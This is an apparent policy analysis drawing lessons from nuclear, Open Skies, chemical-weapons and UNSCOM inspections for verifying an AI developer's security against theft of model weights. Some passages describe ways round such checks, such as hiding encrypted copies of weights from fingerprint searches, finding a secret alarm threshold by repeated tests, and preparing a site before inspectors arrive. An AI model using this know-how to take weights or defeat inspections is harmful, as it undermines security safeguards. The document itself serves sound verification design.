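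When a covered object was not a warhead, the Russians could use a neutron detector to prove it. Only the host had the right to do this. Counting neutrons was enough to show that an object was not nuclear. For other covered objects, the earlier START treaty's *Annex 1 to the Inspection Protocol* had a simpler method, in which an escort lifted part of the cover, or all of it if necessary, until the inspectors could tell whether the object was subject to the treaty.

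**Taking photographs.** If the inspectors had a question about an object or building, they could ask for a photograph, which a Russian escort took with a Russian camera. The two sides agreed on the angle through the viewfinder. The object had to fill at least 80% of the picture's height or width, which left less room for whatever stood behind it. The inspectors took home a print.

The inspectors wrote a report of what they had checked and any disagreements they could not settle with the escorts. American briefing slides published by the Senate Foreign Relations Committee show the American and Russian team chiefs signing an inspection report together, and describe such reports as factual accounts of what happened on site. Both governments therefore had the same document, but an inspector could tell colleagues at home much more than it contained.

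Under the treaty, inspectors did not need to look at every missile, because they chose which one to check after they arrived. If one missile in ten carried an extra warhead, inspectors who checked ten missiles at random over a year would have about a 65% chance of finding at least one violation. A government that cheated would face that risk every year, while the inspectors would see only ten missiles in that year, all with covers on the warheads.

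### Getting a site ready

A base had little time to prepare once the inspectors named it, so it had to do most of the work beforehand. In the United States, the Defense Treaty Inspection Readiness Program helped military sites and defence contractors work out what foreign inspectors might learn during a visit and how to protect anything the treaty did not entitle them to see. Staff can take simple precautions, such as putting papers away, switching off screens, covering unrelated equipment, planning a route that avoids sensitive rooms, and agreeing who will answer questions.

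The two governments also limited what inspectors learned from maps. Under New START, a site diagram had to show the boundaries, the main roads and the buildings intended for treaty weapons, but it could leave out much of the rest of the base. If a host stopped using a building for missiles, it could ask to remove that building from the inspection area, but it had to explain how it would alter the building so that a missile could no longer fit inside or get through the doors.

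The weakness of preparation is that an inspector who sees a covered machine can't tell whether the cover protects a legitimate secret or hides a violation. Missile treaties could often resolve this by size, because a missile doesn't fit in a small space. Greco cites a similar rule in the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe, which let escorts refuse to open any container that measured less than two metres in any dimension, though they still had to say whether it held any weapons the treaty limited.

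### How the inspections ended

New START inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. Washington and Moscow extended the treaty for five years in February 2021. But in August 2022, six months into its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia told the United States that it would not allow inspections to restart for the time being.

Perkovich notes in *No Losers* that Russia suspended its participation in the treaty's transparency measures in February 2023. In his speech announcing the suspension, President Vladimir Putin said that the West had helped Ukraine try to strike Russia's strategic air bases and now wanted to inspect Russian defence sites as well. He had other reasons to put pressure on Washington, so his complaint does not show that inspectors had given anyone useful targeting information. But it does show how war can change a host's view of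 inspection rules, since Russia had accepted the same rules for nine years of inspections.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. The treaty allowed only one extension, so American and Russian inspectors would need a new agreement before they could return to each other's nuclear bases. Perkovich thinks the nuclear arms control system that helped end the Cold War may be beyond repair, and he blames domestic politics as well as new weapons.

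### What an AI security inspection could borrow

Some of these rules would work at an AI developer with few changes. A host could approve the inspectors, escort them, examine their equipment, ban their phones and take any photographs itself. The method for satellite receivers could also help with software. If inspectors needed to run a testing program, they could let the host supply the computer, check it beforehand and seal it until the visit. The host would still worry about the program, but it would not have to connect a rival's machine to its network.

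Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is fairly optimistic about applying this experience to AI. He points out that the strongest nuclear verification systems have no known major failures, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. He also notes that inspections of intermediate-range missiles came before those of long-range ones, so an AI agreement could start with something less sensitive and expand later. His conclusion depends on developing secure ways to inspect AI chips without exposing the data and software on them. Because it concerns rules about how developers train models, it doesn't settle whether inspectors could check defences against theft.

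Counting warheads under covers is a poor model for inspecting an AI developer's security, because no single number sums up that security the way a warhead count sums up a missile's load. An inspector could count 40 employees with access to the weights, as the developer had declared, but 40 careful people may be safer than ten careless ones. The count would also miss anyone who had access but wasn't on the list.

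Inspectors at an AI developer also could not use size to narrow what they check. At Votkinsk, the Americans could ignore most of what left the factory because a missile needed a large railcar. Model weights can leave on a few storage drives in a bag or through a cable, so inspectors could not safely agree to ignore everything smaller than two metres. If they asked to check every drive and connection, they would see a great deal that the developer had good reason to hide.

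Random checks would also be less reassuring at an AI developer. Under a missile treaty, a few undetected extra warheads matter little when each side has more than a thousand, but a thief needs only one unguarded copy of a model's weights. If one of a developer's 1,000 servers holds a forgotten copy, an inspector who checks ten at random has a 1% chance of finding it. Checking all 1,000 would find the copy, but the inspector would then have examined the whole system.

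## Were Open Skies flights arms control or reconnaissance?

New START inspectors could visit only the sites the treaty covered, and the host could hide much of what stood there. The Open Skies Treaty instead let unarmed aircraft from one member photograph any point in another's territory, though it limited the cameras they could use. The flights were meant to let governments check for themselves whether a neighbour was preparing an attack. The United States left the treaty in 2020, after American officials said that Russia appeared to be using the photographs to choose targets.

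President Dwight Eisenhower proposed in 1955, before either side had satellites, that the United States and the Soviet Union allow observation flights over each other's territory, but the Soviet Union refused because it saw the flights as espionage, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2021). President George H. W. Bush revived the proposal in 1989, when both countries were already watching each other from space. The United States, Canada and 22 European countries signed the treaty in March 1992. It came into force in 2002 and grew to 34 members.

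### How a flight worked

Each member had to accept a yearly quota of flights, and any two members had equal rights to fly over each other. Spain's quota, for example, was four flights, and no country could make more than two of them, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

Under the *Treaty on Open Skies* (1992), the observing country had to name its team members and give at least 72 hours' notice before they arrived. The team then submitted a route at least 24 hours before take-off, and the host had four hours to accept it or propose changes. The host could propose changes because of bad weather or a closed airfield, but not to keep the aircraft away from a sensitive site. The team had to finish the flight within 96 hours of arriving.

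Several other rules limited what the observers could collect:

| Rule | What it helped prevent |
|---|---|
| Ordinary cameras could resolve no better than 30 centimetres, heat sensors 50 centimetres and radar three metres | Close study of equipment |
| Every member could help test a new type of aircraft and its sensors before approving them | Hidden capabilities |
| Covers blocked the sensors on the way in and out, and opened only from outside the aircraft | Photography away from the agreed route |
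| The aircraft could not carry equipment for recording radio or other electronic signals | Eavesdropping |
| The host could put monitors on board, including one at each sensor station | Unapproved use of the sensors |
| The aircraft could not circle a point or cross its own path without permission | Long observation of one site |
| The recordings stayed on board until the flight ended, and both sides watched as the crew sealed them | Secret copies |

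The host could also insist on supplying the aircraft and its cameras, much as Russia supplied the satellite receivers for New START inspections.

At a resolution of 30 centimetres, two objects closer together than that blur into one. A family car is about 15 of those units long and six wide, so an analyst could count the cars outside a barracks but not read a number plate. The Congressional Research Service explained that the limits let observers monitor factories, airports and railways without recognising sensitive details, such as those of electronic equipment.

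Any member could get copies of the images from any flight. This rule mainly served openness, but it also helped the host protect itself by showing it exactly what the observers had taken home.

### What American officials feared

The Pentagon knew about the risk years before regular flights began. The Defense Treaty Inspection Readiness Program's *Open Skies Pamphlet* (1995) warned American facilities that several sensors used together might reveal things about a site that no one could otherwise learn, and that any treaty member could obtain the data.

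The public dispute came two decades later. In February 2015, Lieutenant General Vincent Stewart, director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told a congressional hearing that Open Skies "was designed for a different era". He wanted to explain why in a closed session, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Russia’s Open Skies Flights Prompt DIA “Concern”* (2015).

On 22 February 2016, Russia submitted technical data for a Tupolev Tu-154 aircraft with a digital camera, according to Defense News' *Pentagon Official Decries Russian Flights Over US* (2016). Two days later, Admiral Cecil Haney, who commanded America's nuclear forces, told Congress that he worried about what another country could learn about American infrastructure. The Stimson Center quoted him as finding it increasingly hard to judge which weaknesses the data exposed and what it would cost to deal with them.

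At a U.S. House hearing on 2 March, Representative Mike Turner asked Stewart about the "counterintelligence risks" of Russia's digital and infrared sensors. Stewart compared the change from film to digital with going from Polaroids to high-definition video. He said it would give Russia "incredible foundational intelligence on critical infrastructure, bases, ports, all of our facilities".

The digital camera had the same 30-centimetre limit as film. Stewart worried about the number and quality of the images, and what Russian analysts could do with them after the flight. For instance, they could sharpen digital pictures, or use software to compare this year's pictures of a port with last year's and mark any changes.

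Supporters of the treaty thought the alarm came rather late. Brookings' *The Case for Open Skies* (2016) pointed out that members had been discussing digital sensors since 2007, that film cameras were becoming obsolete, and that the US Air Force was buying digital cameras for its own Open Skies aircraft. Officials at the State Department and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had also said that the Russian sensors were within the treaty's limits.

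The parties still fought over approving sensors. The Russian Foreign Ministry complained in *Treaty on Open Skies* (2020) that only the American experts had refused to approve a digital camera on another Russian aircraft in September 2013, and that they gave no reason and agreed only eight months later. In September 2018 the United States again reversed course and certified a Russian aircraft, according to press reports cited by the Congressional Research Service (2019).

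### How much could Russia learn from the flights?

The main reply to Stewart was that Russia could get similar pictures elsewhere. Some commercial satellites offered images with a resolution of 25 centimetres, slightly better than the treaty allowed. Russia also had its own satellites, although some American officials thought better Open Skies cameras might make up for those satellites' weaknesses.

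This reply is convincing for ordinary photographs taken on a clear day. But an aircraft can fly under cloud and choose its route more freely than a satellite can. BITS (2018), a research centre in Berlin, also noted that the treaty allowed heat sensors with far finer resolution than those on commercial satellites, whose thermal images had resolutions of tens of metres. Heat can show which buildings are in use, so Russia might have learned things from an infrared sensor that it could not have learned from images it could buy.

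Hosts could also prepare. The Department of the Navy's internal instruction *SECNAVINST 5710.26A* (2018) provided for six messages to naval facilities about each flight. Three days is long enough to move a secret aircraft into a hangar or postpone a test, but a port or a power station cannot be hidden, and much of what Stewart listed was of that kind.

America's allies had more to lose than America did, because most members had no observation satellites. Governments could also share Open Skies pictures openly, while they usually keep satellite images secret to avoid revealing how good their satellites are. The Finnish Institute of International Affairs' *Turbulence in arms control* counted 22 flights over Russia during the first phase of the war in Ukraine. But the pictures did not end the argument about what Russia was doing. An American official said that flights over Ukraine and western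 Russia in 2014 had produced "valuable data and insights", while the Russian Foreign Ministry claimed that they proved there was no Russian build-up on the border.

If the flights were reconnaissance, the West did more of it. *U.S. to Withdraw From Open Skies Treaty* (Reif and Bugos, 2020) reported that by 2020 the United States had flown over Russia nearly 200 times, and Russia over the United States about 70 times. Russia also complained that NATO countries could pool their pictures of Russia, while it had no comparable partners. The number of flights doesn't measure how much each side learned, though. The United States may have gained less from each flight because it had better satellites, but Russia was also a more closed country, so there was more to learn by flying over it.

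### Why both countries left

Secretary of State Mike Pompeo announced on 21 May 2020 that the United States would withdraw from the treaty. Most of his complaints were about Russia restricting flights. Russia had limited routes over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed territory on the Baltic, to 500 kilometres, closed a ten-kilometre strip beside two breakaway regions of Georgia, and stopped a flight over a large military exercise in 2019. Russia replied that earlier flights had zigzagged over Kaliningrad and disrupted its airport, that it recognised the two regions as independent states outside the treaty, and that the exercise had made the airspace unsafe.

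Pompeo also said Russia appeared to be using Open Skies images to support a plan for precision missile strikes on infrastructure in the United States and Europe. When reporters asked for details, Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Ford said there were some he could not share. He called the practice "not a violation per se", but corrosive to trust. The Russian Foreign Ministry answered that Washington itself had insisted on opening every country's entire territory, and that American aircraft photographed civilian infrastructure in Russia too.

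The US withdrawal took effect on 22 November 2020. By then, Russian Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov wanted the remaining members to promise in writing that they would not pass pictures of Russia to the United States, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. He also wanted a guarantee that Russia could still fly over American bases in their countries. Russia had made one such flight in August, over the US air base at Ramstein, Germany, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal Raises Open Skies Questions*.

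As a candidate, Joe Biden had criticised the US withdrawal, but his administration told Russia in May 2021 that it would not rejoin. President Vladimir Putin signed Russia's withdrawal into law on 7 June, and Russia left that December.

### A lawful picture with a second use

The flights were both arms control and reconnaissance, because the same photograph could serve both purposes. A picture of a rail yard beside an army base can show that no troops are gathering there, but also which bridge to destroy to keep troops from leaving. Russia could have gathered this targeting information without a hidden sensor or an unauthorised route.

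The treaty required members to use the data "exclusively" for the treaty's purposes, and lawyers and officials disagreed about what that ruled out. Canfil (2020), in *The U.S. Will Exit the Open Skies Treaty and It's Unclear Why*, argued that the treaty did not prohibit the use of the images that Pompeo alleged, and noted that little detail was public. Ford had said that such use was not a violation in itself, but he cited the exclusive-use clause against Russia in the New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance and the Challenge of the Next Agreement*.

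The clause would have been very hard to enforce even if everyone had agreed on its meaning. American monitors could watch the camera operators during a flight, but they could not see how analysts in Moscow used the pictures. A flight's route would prove little, since an honest observer also has good reasons to photograph bases and railways. The United States could not easily prove the charge in public without exposing its own intelligence, and Russia had no way to disprove it.

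### What an AI developer could borrow

Certified instruments could work for at least some measurements at an AI developer. The two governments could try out a tool on a test network, examine its software and agree on exactly what it records, much as Open Skies members tested cameras over a ground target. The developer's staff could then sit beside the inspectors who use it.

The developer should also keep a copy of everything the inspectors take. This would be more useful to the developer than a copy of the photographs is to an Open Skies host, because the developer could see which passwords and settings to change, while a government can't move a port that has been photographed.

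The resolution limit would be much harder to copy. It worked because members mostly wanted to find large things, and many of the secrets they wanted to keep were small. An image with a resolution of 30 centimetres shows a column of tanks but not the electronics inside them. In a computer network, one wrong setting may be enough to let a thief take the model weights, so a tool too coarse to reveal that setting would miss the problem. The argument over digital cameras suggests that limiting collection would not be enough either, because analysts can get more out of the same data as their software improves. Inspectors might have to study the records inside the developer's building and leave them there.

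Three days' notice would also weaken an AI inspection more than it weakened Open Skies flights. An engineer can delete a forbidden copy of the weights in minutes and restore it after the inspectors leave, whereas nobody can hide an airfield in three days.

Sharing the findings with every member would be dangerous. Under Open Skies, a picture showing no troops near a border could reassure every government that saw it, but a report of an unrepaired security flaw gives every government a possible way in, including those that could never have found the flaw themselves. Suppose an AI treaty had 34 members, and each of the 33 that received a report had a 2% chance of leaking or misusing it within a year. If those chances were independent, there would be almost an even chance that at least one of them did. Members might also pass the report to friendly countries outside the treaty, as Lavrov feared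 they would with pictures of Russia.

Sharing has some merit, because developers in different countries may use the same chips and software and so have the same flaws. The inspectors could give the details to the developer first and tell the other members once it had fixed the problem. Fewer governments would then know about an unfixed flaw, but the inspecting side would still know from the first day.

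## What can managed access hide, and would it work at an AI developer?

American and Russian missile inspectors mostly went to places that both governments had already listed as weapons sites. But a government could make chemical weapons in almost any chemical plant, so the treaty that bans them, in force since 1997, lets any member demand a short-notice visit, called a challenge inspection, to any site in another member's territory. Inspectors may have to search factories and laboratories full of secrets unrelated to weapons, so the treaty also lets the host use managed access, a set of agreed limits on what the inspectors may see.

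This is probably arms control's closest precedent for inspecting an AI developer, where commercial secrets and government work may be in the same building as what the inspectors came to check.

### From the request to the gate

The Chemical Weapons Convention sets out the procedure in *Part X. Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. A government that suspects another of making nerve agent at a fertiliser factory, for example, sends a request to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the international body that employs the inspectors. The request must describe the site, the suspected violation and the information behind the suspicion. The head of the OPCW picks the team, which cannot include anyone from either country, but the accusing government may send its own observer.

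A council of 41 member states can stop the inspection within 12 hours if it considers the request frivolous or abusive. The international lawyer Masahiko Asada explained in a chapter of *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (Thakur and Haru, 2006) that this is unlikely because three-quarters of all the council's members have to vote against the inspection, so any member that abstains or stays away in effect supports it. The treaty gives the host no right to refuse and sets no limit on how many inspections a country can request.

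The deadlines run from the moment the inspectors land:

| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| At least 12 hours before landing | The host learns which site the team wants to inspect |
| Within 12 hours of landing | The host starts recording the vehicles that leave the site |
| Within 24 hours | The host accepts the boundary that the accusing government drew, or proposes another |
| Within 36 hours | The host brings the team to the boundary |
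| Up to 72 hours after that | The two sides negotiate the boundary, and the host's version stands if they cannot agree |
| Within 108 hours of landing | The team gets inside |
| For up to 84 hours | The team inspects, and can stay longer only if the host agrees |

The host's version of the boundary must include the whole area in the original request, so the host cannot use it to shrink the inspection. While the inspection team waits, it can take samples of air, soil and waste water just outside the boundary. It can also inspect departing lorries, but not people or their private cars.

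Asada added the 12 hours' notice to the 108-hour wait and found that a host could have about five days to prepare. He thought a cheating host's own records of departing vehicles would be "utterly meaningless". However, other experts had argued that five days was not enough to clean up a chemical weapons plant, because modern instruments could find traces in the equipment even after a thorough scrub.

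### What the host can cover

The host has to let the inspectors into the area they asked for, but it can negotiate how much they see in each place. Under the convention, it may:

- remove sensitive papers from offices
- cover displays, stores and equipment, including computers
- log off computers and turn off anything that displays data
- limit the analysis of samples to whether chemicals on the treaty's lists are present
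- let the inspectors choose a certain number of buildings or rooms at random, instead of entering all of them
- in exceptional cases, allow only individual inspectors into part of the site.

A host that withholds something must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that the withheld item is unrelated to the suspected violation. For example, it could let an inspector look into a room from the doorway, or lift part of a cover. Seeing one corner of a covered military radio may be enough to show that it isn't a chemical reactor, while the radio's settings stay hidden. The host may use these measures to protect national security, but not to conceal a violation.

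The inspectors, for their part, must start with the least intrusive method they find acceptable and must not look for unrelated information. If they collect some anyway, they must not keep it.

### Practice inspections and a fictional factory

The British government held practice inspections at its own sites, mainly to learn how to protect military and intelligence secrets. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) reports the lessons that John Walker of the British Foreign Office drew from them. Walker concluded that no building is too sensitive for some form of access, provided the host prepares carefully. He also advised hosts to be open wherever they had nothing to protect, because this made inspectors more likely to trust them. But when hosts seemed too helpful, inspectors suspected they were being steered.

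In one British exercise, the person playing the accusing government's observer was told to collect intelligence and given a list of things to find out, so the hosts kept the observer in a small room for the whole inspection. The observer then called a press conference and angrily accused them of hiding essential information. Confining the observer may have protected the hosts' secrets, but it also made them look guilty when they had done nothing wrong.

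Walker's lessons are sensible advice from someone with experience, but they are limited as evidence. They don't include how many secrets inspectors picked up or how many violations they missed, and a host in an exercise has much less to lose than a government with a real weapons plant.

Britain and at least seven other countries had held practice inspections by 2002, all with teams of about ten people. To see what might go wrong at a bigger site, Tucker brought together 28 experts from eight countries in Washington that May. They discussed a fictional inspection by a team of 30 at a chemical complex with about 50 buildings on 700 acres.

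In the scenario, the host kept the inspectors outside for the full 108 hours. It then sent the workers home, supposedly to make the inspectors' job easier. Only the manager of the complex stayed, and the inspectors had to wait outside several buildings because nobody could find the keys.

At the research laboratory, the inspectors had to choose five of the 15 rooms at random by number, and the host let them enter only those. All five were empty. On the way out, the team leader noticed what looked like a high-security area, but the host refused to open it because it was not one of the five. If one of the 15 rooms had contained illegal work, the inspectors would have had a one-in-three chance of choosing it.

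Some of the experts thought this was probably a misuse of random selection, which works best for spaces that look alike and have the same purpose, such as a row of storage bunkers. Several experts suggested that the inspectors should first have walked past all the rooms with the doors open and then picked five to search.

Testing for chemicals was also difficult. The OPCW estimated that a team could collect and analyse at most about seven samples during an inspection. The fictional host refused to allow samples from some drums of what looked like chemical waste and offered waste water instead. It also insisted on software that hides part of the result. At the strictest of its five settings, the software reports only whether a sample contains any of the chemicals that the treaty controls most tightly, so a chemist who gets a "no" cannot tell whether the machine is working properly.

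The inspectors in the scenario found no banned chemicals but left with unanswered questions, and the host demanded damages. Tucker warned against treating managed access as a cure-all, because it protects the host's secrets and offers the inspectors few benefits, if any.

### Secrecy rules and the right to refuse

Covers and closed doors cannot hide everything, so the convention has a Confidentiality Annex to protect what inspectors learn. Under the OPCW's *Policy on Confidentiality* (2017), information is confidential if the country it came from says so, or if the head of the OPCW thinks its release could cause harm. Inspectors who come across irrelevant secrets must protect them and eventually dispose of them. Governments that receive confidential information from the OPCW may use it only for the convention's purposes.

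The same approach applies to the inspection report. The host sees a draft within 20 days and can identify unrelated secrets that it wants to keep from other members. Details about the suspected violation go into an appendix that stays at the OPCW.

The OPCW's confidentiality office received three reports of minor incidents in 2002, none of which exposed confidential information, according to a chapter by Robert Mathews in Thakur and Haru. That is a good record for handling documents, but it is weak evidence about spying, because an inspector who privately describes a site to an intelligence service is unlikely to report it.

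The observer is a more obvious weakness. The inspectors must tell the observer what they find, but the observer does not have the same duty to protect sensitive information and can contact the accusing government throughout the visit. The host can refuse to admit the observer, but the inspectors will record the refusal in their report. In an AI inspection, the same arrangement would put a rival's representative alongside a neutral team.

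The United States added a further protection in 1998 with a law, now in the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, that lets the president refuse an inspection of any American facility after determining that the inspection may threaten national security. The convention contains no right of refusal, so a president could violate it by using this power.

American officials also need a criminal search warrant for a challenge inspection if the site's owner does not consent. To get one, they must show a judge probable cause, while the convention requires only a concern about a possible violation. If several owners refuse, the officials need a warrant for each. An AI developer may rent its computers from one company in a building that belongs to another, so getting the warrants could use up much of the 108 hours.

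Congress might want a similar right of refusal in any AI treaty, and the other side would presumably expect one too. Each government could then keep inspectors away from the developer its rival most wanted to examine.

### A right that no one has used

In 1992, some people expected at least three or four challenge inspections a year once the convention came into force. No country had requested one by July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Members had asked the OPCW for other kinds of missions instead, in Syria, Britain and elsewhere.

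Many members have not prepared for a challenge inspection either. The OPCW reported that 51 of its 193 members had not said where inspectors should enter the country, and 107 had not said which radio frequencies they could use.

The lack of requests could mean that the threat of inspection deters cheating. But by 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention, and Cuba had accused the United States, without either accuser requesting an inspection. Tucker thought governments also had to consider politics, the risk of exposing their intelligence sources and the chance that the accused country would demand an inspection in return. Rivals in an AI treaty would have the same reasons to hesitate.

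As a result, nobody knows how well managed access works in a challenge inspection when the host is really cheating or the accusing government is really spying. The convention has detailed rules to copy, but the only evidence of how they work comes from exercises.

### An invented inspection of an AI developer

Suppose two rival states copy these rules into an AI treaty, and one then demands an inspection of a developer that keeps its best model in two halls of a data centre. The inspectors have 84 hours to check five claims about the developer's security.

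Inspectors would have trouble before they got inside, because a challenge inspection needs a single continuous boundary and the developer's engineers may be able to reach its computers from other cities. If the developer logged off its computers, the inspectors would also lose much more than chemical inspectors do, because a lot of the evidence at an AI developer is on the computers. In 2002 the OPCW did not recruit experts in forensic computing, because its inspectors were looking for chemicals.

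**"No single employee can copy the weights."** The developer uses software that requires a second person to approve any copy. During an inspection, the developer would hide the approvers' names and the software's settings. The inspectors could choose an employee by number from an anonymous list and watch that person try to copy a dummy file without approval. If the software blocks the attempt, the inspectors know that it works for that employee and that file, but not whether the administrator who maintains it can switch it off. They could find out from the settings, but a spy could also use the settings to work out which administrator to recruit.

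**"Every copy of the weights is in the two halls."** The inspectors could check the locks, then choose computers elsewhere and watch the developer's staff search them. To keep other files private, the staff would look only for the weights' digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from a file's contents. A compressed or encrypted copy has a different fingerprint, so the search would miss it. Records of past file transfers might reveal such a copy, but the developer would want to hide those records because they also show how its network is connected.

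**"Nobody can carry the weights out of the building."** Guards search everyone who leaves and scan their bags for storage drives. The developer would hide the scanner's settings and the guards' schedule, but an inspector could still test the search by walking towards the exit with a drive in a coat pocket. This is a good test of whether the guards can find a drive, but not of whether they usually do, because they will be unusually careful during an international inspection. The inspectors would also need the power to search people leaving a site, which the convention doesn't give them.

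The fourth claim is that **an alarm goes off if someone copies the weights slowly**. The developer would hide the alarm rules, and the inspectors could ask its staff to move a dummy file at a chosen speed. An alarm at 100 gigabytes a day would not show that ten gigabytes a day would also set it off. Testing more speeds would give stronger proof, but it would also reveal the secret limit, the lowest speed that sets off the alarm. If that limit is below 1,000 gigabytes a day, inspectors who halve the range with each test can find it to within one gigabyte in ten tests. It would be safer to write one speed into the treaty and test only that. The developer could then set its real limit lower and keep it secret.

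Finally, the developer claims that **it repairs serious flaws within 30 days**. It could black out the descriptions in its repair records and let the inspectors pick 20 records at random. They could confirm that the dates were within the limit, and perhaps compare them with overtime sheets or invoices, which the experts in Washington recommended for checking a factory's account. But they could not tell whether each flaw was serious, whether the repair worked, or whether the staff had left some flaws out of the records.

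### When the cover hides the evidence

Lifting a corner of the cover is enough for the military radio because the inspectors only need to know that it is irrelevant. Showing only a part would not work for the security controls that inspectors come to an AI developer to check. If the developer showed them a third of its alarm rules, it would reveal those rules without proving anything about the rest.

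Tests with dummy files get around some of this. They are most useful when a thief would have to do much the same thing as the tester, such as carrying a drive past a guard, and much less useful when a thief could look for an exception that nobody tested.

The other weakness is that the developer has time to prepare. Five days may be too short to remove every trace of nerve agent from a factory, but it is plenty of time to change computer settings for the visit. The system's logs would probably hold the best evidence of the change, but the developer has good reason to hide them from inspectors.

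An inspection in Syria, though not a challenge inspection, shows how delay can undermine a finding of no violations. According to Greengarden's *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, the OPCW told the Syrian government on 19 January 2017 that it would inspect the Barzah research centre ten days later. Syria postponed the visit, citing security. The inspectors did not get in until 25 February, and even then they did not inspect every area. Another team visited in November and saw nothing that broke the convention, but the United States, Britain and France bombed the centre the following April, claiming that it was part of Syria's chemical weapons programme.

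Greengarden suspects that Syria could have moved or hidden chlorine before the first visit, which came more than five weeks after the OPCW gave notice. He had no proof that the centre had held any, and its scientists said they worked on medicines. Because of the delay, the inspectors' failure to find anything could not settle whether chlorine had been there.

Preparation can also mislead inspectors even when nobody is cheating. An AI developer might sensibly send most of its staff home during a visit, as the host did in the fictional inspection, to keep foreign inspectors from getting to know them. But the inspectors would then not see how staff use the security system every day, including whether they share passwords or approve one another's requests without reading them.

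Shorter notice would make it harder for the developer to stage what inspectors see, but the developer needs some time to hide legitimate secrets. One compromise is to vary the notice with the type of check. Inspectors could arrive unannounced in the lobby to test whether the guards find a hidden drive, but give five days' notice before going further into the building.

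## How did UN inspections in Iraq come to serve national intelligence services?

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire and set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to verify it. Iraq therefore had much less say over what inspectors saw than hosts have under the Chemical Weapons Convention, where they can negotiate this. Washington admitted that American intelligence later used UNSCOM's work to listen to Saddam Hussein's security forces. American intelligence apparently also used UNSCOM's equipment to listen to the Iraqi army, but Washington refused to discuss this.

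Security Council Resolution 687 required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and any missile with a range above 150 kilometres. UNSCOM was responsible for checking this, while the International Atomic Energy Agency dealt with the nuclear programme. According to the Arms Control Association, Iraq bore the burden of proof and had to declare its weapons and accept whatever monitoring the inspectors thought necessary. Economic sanctions would continue until it complied. *The Case of the Spies Without a Country* (Weiner, 1999) reports that UNSCOM's leaders thought the work might take as little as a year. More than 7,000 inspectors worked on it over seven years without finishing.

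### Why the inspectors turned to spies

UNSCOM never had an intelligence section of its own, TIME reported in January 1999, so it relied on help from governments that did. The United States lent it a U-2 spy plane and crew and gave it satellite photographs. Richard Butler, UNSCOM's second chairman, said that at least 40 other countries had contributed. Many inspectors were seconded, meaning a government lent them to UNSCOM but remained their employer. Britain, France and Russia sent intelligence and weapons experts, including a senior KGB officer.

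UNSCOM tried to keep its findings from these governments. *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say* (Lynch, 1999) reports that inspectors had to sign a contract promising never to reveal what they found. Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who chaired UNSCOM before Butler, told Gellman (1999) that some American team leaders had reported directly to Washington in 1991 and that he had stopped this. But a senior American official said in January 1999 that Washington had, "of course", debriefed its inspectors after they left. Any inspector who described a site in one of those debriefings broke the contract.

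Iraq's deception gave UNSCOM good reason to want better intelligence. During the Gulf War, Iraq had set out decoy missiles and driven the real ones around on trucks, and Ekeus said it later used similar tricks on inspectors. In August 1995, Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had helped run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan and described how Iraq hid them. He said the Special Security Organization and the Special Republican Guard were in charge of the concealment.

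Those two organisations also guarded Saddam and his palaces, and they used the same encrypted radio frequencies for both jobs. Anyone who listened to those frequencies for evidence of hidden weapons would therefore also learn how Saddam's bodyguards worked.

### Scanners in backpacks

Scott Ritter, a former US Marine officer and a leading UNSCOM inspector, came up with the idea of eavesdropping. *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999) reports that on a trip to Israel in 1995, he asked Israeli intelligence for commercial radio scanners and recorders. Ekeus approved the plan in 1996, and inspectors began carrying the equipment around Iraq in backpacks.

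The inspectors recorded Saddam's security forces but could not decode the recordings, so they delivered the tapes by hand to analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States. Some tapes contained warnings that inspectors were on their way, and orders to hide banned material. The translations came back too late to catch anyone, but UNSCOM learned from them how Iraq hid things. The British analysts had to go through thousands of hours of conversation, and 99% of it was useless, according to TIME.

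Ekeus said he told Security Council members in early 1997 that the search for weapons might also produce information useful for tracking Saddam. Ritter told Lynch that his team had learned a great deal about presidential security, but that if anything concerned Saddam's personal safety, "we would dump it". He could promise this only for his own team, because the tapes had also gone to analysts from three governments, and UNSCOM could not control what they did with the information.

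By the end of 1997, Butler worried about what would happen if the Iraqis searched an inspector and found a scanner. In March 1998 the United States replaced the scanners with automatic receivers. TIME reported that agents of the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency entered Baghdad as members of UNSCOM and hid the receivers in ordinary objects. The receivers picked out the frequencies that interested the National Security Agency (NSA) and sent the signals by satellite to its headquarters in Maryland.

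The new system was safer for the inspectors, but it let the United States decide what UNSCOM would learn. The United States allowed only Butler and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer, to see the results. Israel had supplied complete transcripts, but the NSA sent only partial ones. Some UNSCOM officials became so suspicious that the Americans arranged for them to visit the NSA and look at the raw material. American officials insisted that they passed on everything relevant to the inspections, but as Lippman and Gellman pointed out, UNSCOM had no way to verify this.

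Ritter claimed that Washington had pressed Britain and Israel to withdraw so that it could control the operation. He also said that UNSCOM had received no briefings from the new system by the time he resigned in August 1998. American officials replied that they had cut off only Ritter. They were concerned about his marriage to a Russian and a Justice Department investigation into whether he had improperly given secrets to Israel. Butler denied ever handing control of an UNSCOM operation to the Americans.

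### What Washington and Butler denied

When the story broke in early January 1999, State Department spokesman James Rubin said that, as he understood it, the United States had never worked with anyone at UNSCOM to collect information "for the purpose of undermining the Iraqi regime". Lippman and Goshko (1999), in *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*, noted that this wording left open the possibility that an operation meant to find weapons had produced information that Washington used for something else.

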